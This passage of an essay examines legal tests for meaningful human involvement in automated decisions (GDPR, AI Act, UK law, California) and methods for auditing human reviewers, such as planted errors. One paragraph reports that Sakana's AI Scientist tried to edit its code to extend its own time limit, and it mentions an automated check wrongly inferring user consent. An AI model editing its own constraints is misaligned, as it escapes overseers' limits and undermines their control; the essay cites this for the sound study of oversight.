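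For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But if both rely on the confidence figure the system displays, their errors will coincide and the rate could stay close to 10%. The benefit of a second verifier therefore depends on her judging independently, which the requirement to verify separately may not guarantee.

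Baum and Laux point out that lawyers often treat Article 22 and Article 14 as imposing the same requirement. Many read Article 22 as requiring a person to review each decision before it takes effect, whereas Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring a person who is able and prepared to intervene. An organisation could therefore satisfy one article and not the other. Suppose a benefits system refuses a claim after two hours unless an official vetoes the refusal. She may be a good overseer under Article 14, alert to faults and able to stop the system. But if she did not look at a particular claim before the time ran out, its refusal was probably solely automated under Article 22, and the claimant should get that article's safeguards.

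### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since changed it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning automated analysis that evaluates or predicts things about a person. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

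The Act also reduces the incentive to pretend that a human was involved. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An employer who doesn't want to read every application can therefore admit this and provide the safeguards. Some employers will still prefer to claim that a human reviews the applications, because the safeguards cost money.

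For the intelligence services, the Act has a much weaker test. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. If someone could have intervened but never looked, the decision is not entirely automated. The officer in the benefits example who let the two hours pass would have had such an opportunity.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on the general test. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

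- assess the decision at a point where this has an "actual impact on the outcome"
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

A human reviewer has to check every decision about a person before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

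"Actual impact" is better read as requiring that the decision would have been different if the reviewer had judged differently, whether she approved or rejected the proposal. If it required her to change the decision, a careful reviewer who approved 98 of 100 proposals would have been meaningfully involved only twice.

Designing a system does not count as involvement in its decisions, because the design happens long before the decisions. But the ICO also says that software which merely applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, isn't making a decision of its own. The distinction may be hard to apply. A list that matches treatments with permitted diagnoses, like Cigna's, looks more like a fixed rule than a prediction about a patient. An insurer might argue that the person who wrote the list made the decision, and that it doesn't matter how long the doctors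 spent on each claim.

The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a separate statutory code is not likely to take effect until 2027. In November 2026, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described that code as forthcoming, while the ICO was collecting evidence about AI agents. The ICO mentions human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging way to control agents, and accepts that extra approval steps may add "friction". Users of coding agents often approve requests without reading them, so an approval step would not by itself meet the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement.

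### Real for some applicants, token for others

The ICO found evidence that employers were using recruitment tools to make solely automated decisions, though most of the employers thought the tools only supported their managers' decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked on each one.

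The same manager, using the same tool, can therefore be meaningfully involved in one decision and not in the next. The people who most need a review are also the least likely to get one, because a manager weighs up the answers of applicants who reach the interview stage but not those of someone given a red score by mistake.

### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, lending and healthcare, when technology fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it and any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Otherwise, the business generally has to notify people beforehand,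 explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

The words "any other relevant information" matter because a reviewer who sees only the score has little basis for disagreeing with it. The calls and records gave the child protection workers in Allegheny County such a basis.

### What each rule leaves untested

| Rule | Conditions for a judgement of one's own | Conditions for influence | Evidence of changed outcomes |
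|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Competence, and attention to the relevant data | Authority to change the decision | Regulators require actual influence but set no measure |
| SCHUFA judgment | None | How strongly the lender draws on the score | Partly, through how closely decisions follow scores |
| AI Act Article 14 | Understanding of the system, and awareness of automation bias | Power to disregard, override, reverse or stop | None |
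| UK Act and draft guidance | Training, and attention to the relevant data | Authority, used before the decision applies | "Actual impact" and a record, but no measure |
| California's rules | Ability to interpret the output, and analysis of other information | Authority to change the decision | None |

Most of the rules test whether the reviewer has power and competence, which overlap with two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight: causal power and epistemic access. None of the rules tests whether she would judge an equivalent case the same way. They don't test her intentions either, so the racist who overrode university admissions could pass them all, and his decisions would have to be challenged under discrimination law.

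One reason to test reviewers' power and competence first is that an organisation can establish both before it makes any decisions. Another is that a rule requiring changed outcomes would be easy to satisfy without proper review. If regulators expected reviewers to override 5% of proposals, an office could tell its staff to reject one file in 20, whether or not anything was wrong with it.

### Evidence an organisation could show

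European regulators and the ICO both expect organisations to document human involvement, but a box marked "reviewed" shows only that someone clicked it. To show that a reviewer took part in a particular decision, an organisation would need records of the system's proposal, the material the reviewer opened, her reasons, and the final outcome, including whether anyone later reversed the reviewer's decision. Workload figures can sometimes disprove a claim of careful review. For example, someone who handles 200 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has an average of two minutes and 15 seconds for each.

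The figures also have to be separate for each kind of decision. Suppose the ICO's recruitment tool marks 400 applicants green and 600 red. The manager reads all the green applications and rejects 120 of them, then reads only 30 of the red ones but rejects all 600. Her employer could truthfully report that she overrode the tool in 12% of cases, even though nobody read the answers of 570 people she rejected.

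A planted-error test would expose this. If the employer added strong applications with false red scores, and the manager chose at random which 30 red applications to open, she would open only about 5% of the planted ones. The test would show how she usually works, but not whether she read a particular applicant's answers, so a court hearing that applicant's case would still need the individual record.

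## What makes an overseer's judgement count for more?

Most of the remedies that researchers have tested help an overseer form a judgement but do nothing to make it take effect. They suit overseers like a hiring manager who rejects red-scored applicants without reading their applications. She already has the authority to interview any of them, but she has formed no judgement about them, so more authority would not help those applicants. Teaching a benefits reviewer to read more carefully, however, would achieve nothing if her manager reinstates every decision she rejects.

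### Judging before seeing the proposal

An office can stop a reviewer from copying the system's proposal by hiding it until she has recorded her own answer. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they can accept a suggestion automatically. Others delay the suggestion or prompt people to say why it might be wrong. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they did this more reliably than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

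Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing designs on 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted mistakes. Before judging each draft, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and the "what if" group accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from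 the control group.

In an adjusted analysis in the same paper, the "assumptions" group had less than half the control group's odds of being accurate. However, the analysis ranks the four groups in the reverse order of the raw results and also reverses which tasks were harder. Ghosh and colleagues may therefore have coded accuracy backwards, in which case the analysis would favour looking for assumptions over doing nothing. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so an office shouldn't choose a design by asking staff which one they like.

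Judging first also takes more time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to decide a claim from scratch and four to check a proposal, judging first more than doubles the work. A quicker option is to make proposals easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A link to the payslip behind a proposal might make checking that easy, but three paragraphs of reasoning might not.

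Many systems require a reason only when the reviewer disagrees, which makes agreeing quicker. Requiring a reason either way removes that incentive. Ghosh and colleagues list giving reasons for acceptance or rejection among the designs that have reduced overreliance, but this doesn't show how much the reasons for agreement contribute. Reasons can also be empty, since many of Wu's raters justified choices they had never made. A stricter rule would require the reviewer to cite a fact from the file that the proposal doesn't mention, so she would have to open the file. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for 200 files a day would take a reviewer 100 minutes.

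### Planted errors at airports

Airports plant errors every day by projecting pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When a screener raises an alarm, the X-ray machine immediately shows whether the threat was planted. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

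Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to get a reliable score. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its new reliability is

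k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 images, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. If the same numbers held in a benefits office that planted six errors a day among a reviewer's 200 files, the office would have a rough score after 17 working days but would need about 65 for a sound basis for disciplining her.

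The scores also predicted how screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. So performance on planted threats is some guide to performance on real ones. But the hit rate for planted threats probably overstates how well screeners detect real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. The problem affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. An office can expect similar trouble if its planted claims look odd, because reviewers may learn to recognise the plants instead of the errors.

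Airports also plant threats because people miss more of what they rarely see. The evidence that this keeps detection up is less direct. In the simulated screening task of *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, changing the share of bags that contained a threat changed how readily screeners raised an alarm, as signal detection theory predicts. Planted threats could therefore plausibly make screeners readier to stop real ones, but neither the four-year analysis nor the study of realism compared screeners who saw planted threats with screeners who did not.

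### Workload limits and fewer decisions

European rules limit continuous X-ray inspection to 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that the limit probably came from laboratory studies of vigilance, in which people watch for simple signals. It did not come from research on X-ray screening. At one airport, the researchers let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes at a time while 19 others kept to the usual limit. When the workload was low or average, the hit rate on planted threats stayed stable throughout the session. When the workload was high, screeners sped up and caught fewer threats as time went on.

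Buser and colleagues describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez that found the same pattern. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 87% after half an hour, so the share of threats they missed more than doubled.

The evidence on long sessions is less consistent. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task*, certified screeners detected fewer threats after the first hour of a four-hour task and spent less of their time actively searching. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found no decline in performance over 60 minutes, with or without breaks, although breaks made screeners less distressed. For a benefits office, these results support a limit on files per hour more strongly than a limit on minutes per session. The office would have to run its own tests to find the right number, because reading a claim is very different from looking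 at a bag. The cost is mostly staff, since halving each reviewer's files requires twice as many reviewers.

Asking for fewer decisions leaves overseers more time for each one without extra staff. A developer who can spend 30 minutes a day on approvals has 15 seconds for each of 120 prompts, or three minutes for each of ten. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that people use larger decisions to express a view. A decision about a plan can also have more influence because it comes before the work and can redirect all of it.

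*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which small groups of experts had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. But they also liked concentrating on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors. The workshops are therefore better evidence of which strategies reviewers will tolerate than of which ones work.

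Overseers who approve larger decisions leave details unexamined, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that people may accept a plausible plan as uncritically as any other AI output. Passi and Singh argue that designers should deliberately place interruptions where a small mistake could become a serious failure. For example, an agent could ask for approval of its plan, and again before any step it can't undo.

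### Better ratings for training

Raters already influence a model through their combined labels, so efforts to improve rating try to ensure that each label reflects a real preference. Developers can repeat some items to identify raters who contradict themselves. They can't replace this test with selective recruitment, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. The researchers recommend that developers respond according to the cause, by dropping or giving less weight to answers from people with no view, rewriting questions whose wording determined the answer, and interpreting preferences that people constructed on the spot with caution.

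A "no preference" option lets raters identify the first kind of answer themselves. Suppose that 100 people compare two chatbot answers. 45 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 have no view. The effect of the option depends on what those 40 would do without it:

| What the 40 people without a view do | Share of labels for A | Score gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 65% | 0.62 |
| Mostly choose B because it is longer (36 of 40) | 49% | −0.04 |
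| Say they have no preference, and the developer omits them | 75% | 1.10 |

If raters without a view choose at random, they only shrink A's lead over B. If most of them choose the longer answer, B, it wins even though raters with a view prefer A by three to one. The form should distinguish "equally good" from "I can't judge", because "equally good" suggests that the two scores should be close, while "I can't judge" gives no information about them. Offering "I can't judge" leaves the developer with fewer labels, and raters in a hurry may use it to skip difficult comparisons.

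Stating the criteria, for example that "helpful" means "gives correct information that the user can act on", reduces misunderstandings between raters but gives the developer more say over the labels. Group discussion can also reveal these misunderstandings, and it lets one rater point out a factual error that the others missed. But it may also lead people to copy the most confident speaker, so each rater should record a judgement before and after the discussion. Discussion is also expensive, because five people who discuss one comparison for six minutes use half an hour of paid time.

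These methods matter to users only if they improve the trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency does so. Ali and colleagues' results with a five-point scale show that the rating form can affect a model, but not that repeated items, abstentions or discussion would improve it. To find out, a developer could spend the same budget on each method, train one model on each set of labels, and have people who produced none of the labels compare the models' answers. The budgets should be equal because a method that produces better labels may produce far fewer of them for the same money.

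### Rules written in advance

A person can influence decisions she never sees. Suppose a policy officer in the benefits office thinks it unfair to refuse a claim over a missing document before the claimant has had 14 days to send it. She writes this down as a rule, and a second program, the automated reviewer, blocks every proposed refusal that breaks it. She doesn't approve individual claims, but the outcomes depend on her preference, because they would be different if she had written 28 days or no rule at all.

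The office can measure this influence by reprocessing last month's proposals without the rule. If 60 of 2,000 outcomes change, the rule determined those 60. Nobody can measure a human reviewer's influence this way, because she can't redo the month with different preferences.

Rules written in advance can miss cases a person would have caught, as in the experiment on agent permissions. Someone also has to check that the system follows the rule. A person can inspect a random sample of outcomes, including those the automated reviewer let through. If she finds no violations among 300 outcomes, the true violation rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample of that size would contain no violations only about 5% of the time. The system must also be unable to change the rule. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments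 ran over the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

A vague rule leaves much of the decision to the automated reviewer. "Allow a reasonable time for documents" could mean three days or thirty. The office can detect vagueness by having two different AI models apply the rule to the same claims and looking at where they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rule is clear, because both models may misread it in the same way, much as Claude Code's automated check sometimes wrongly concluded that a user had consented.

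A rule may no longer express what its author wants, even if the system follows it perfectly. To check, the office can show her some of the claims the system decided, without the outcomes, and ask how she would decide them. It should also show her the totals, since she may agree with each refusal and still object to the pattern, like the research-group head whose agent kept turning down her students. An expiry date would prompt her to reconsider the rule, although she could renew it without thinking.

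The framework by Gaube and colleagues suggests dividing these checks between a compliance layer, which enforces obligations, and a systemic layer, which looks at results over time and can redesign the system. In the benefits office, an auditor could check whether the system follows the rule while the policy officer examines whether the rule still makes sense. The framework is a proposal, so it doesn't show how well this division works in practice.

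A rule gives influence over decisions to whoever wrote it. Caseworkers who think 14 days is too short have no influence on these refusals, however firm their view, and if the software company wrote the rule, nobody in the office may have any. The office should therefore not name its caseworkers as the overseers of those decisions. The person who wrote the rule can still exercise real oversight, provided she has a considered view about the kinds of claim it decides. Caseworkers can regain some influence if they can suspend the rule for a claim and require her to respond.

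The objection is also about blame. Passi and Singh argue that users are often blamed for failures they had no practical way to prevent, and that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for oversight. A rule with a named author makes it easier to hold the right person responsible.

### An audit of one review team

Used together, several of these methods can show what is wrong with a particular team. In an invented example, six reviewers in a benefits office each check 100 proposals a day, or 12,000 a month between them, and override 2% of them.

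The office first plants 300 wrong refusals over a month. Half contain an error visible on the summary screen, such as an omitted child, and the other half contain an error visible only in an attached document.

| Where the error was visible | Planted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Summary screen | 150 | 105 (70%) |
| Attached document only | 150 | 15 (10%) |

The reviewers also rejected 2% of proposals that senior staff had confirmed as correct. Their d′ is therefore about 2.6 for errors on the summary screen and 0.8 for errors in attachments. They are good at spotting errors on the summary screen but probably don't open many attachments. The office could check this in the software's logs. Showing the relevant document next to the proposal would help more than a course on automation bias. The results aren't reliable enough to rank individual reviewers, because each saw only 50 planted errors,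 which gives a reliability of about 0.54 by the airport formula.

To test the team's influence, the office lets the 120 rejections go through the normal process and intercepts the claims just before a letter goes out. Managers have upheld 114 of the rejections (95%), so lack of authority is not the team's main problem.

The office then has two reviewers independently decide each of 400 real claims. One of the two, chosen at random, sees the system's proposal. Reviewers who see the proposal disagree with it on 12 claims, and those who don't see it reach a different decision from the system on 72. A senior panel then decides every claim on which either reviewer differed from the system, without knowing who made which decision. The panel sides against the system on 24 of them.

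| Who decided | Known errors in 400 claims |
|---|---|
| The system alone | 24 |
| Reviewers who did not see the proposal | 48 |
| Reviewers who saw the proposal | 20 |

Seeing the system's proposal removed most of the reviewers' disagreement with it, so the team's usual 98% approval rate is weak evidence of what its members would have decided independently. But hiding the proposals from everyone would be a mistake, since reviewers who worked without them made twice as many known errors as the system. Those reviewers also found all 24 of the system's known errors, while colleagues who saw the proposals corrected only 8. For high-stakes claims, the office could therefore collect a judgement from someone who hasn't seen the proposal and have another person settle any disagreement. Ordinary review reduced errors from 24 to 20, through 8 good overrides and 4 bad ones, which are too few to prove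 that it helps.

Six weeks later, each reviewer again decides 40 claims that she first decided unaided, with the names changed and the order shuffled. Across the team, 204 of the 240 decisions (85%) match the originals. On 180 routine claims, reviewers repeat their decision 95% of the time, which is good evidence of real preferences. The other 60 claims depend on whether two people who share a home count as a couple. Reviewers repeat only 55% of those decisions, close to the 50% that tossing a coin would give. Reading the files more carefully may not help, because the reviewers seem to have no settled idea of what counts as a couple. The office should agree on a clearer criterion and repeat the test.

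If a normal check takes four and a half minutes and an unaided decision takes ten, the audit uses about 130 hours of the reviewers' time, plus the panel's. That is about 14% of the team's working hours for one month, or a little over 1% of its yearly hours if the office does the audit once a year.
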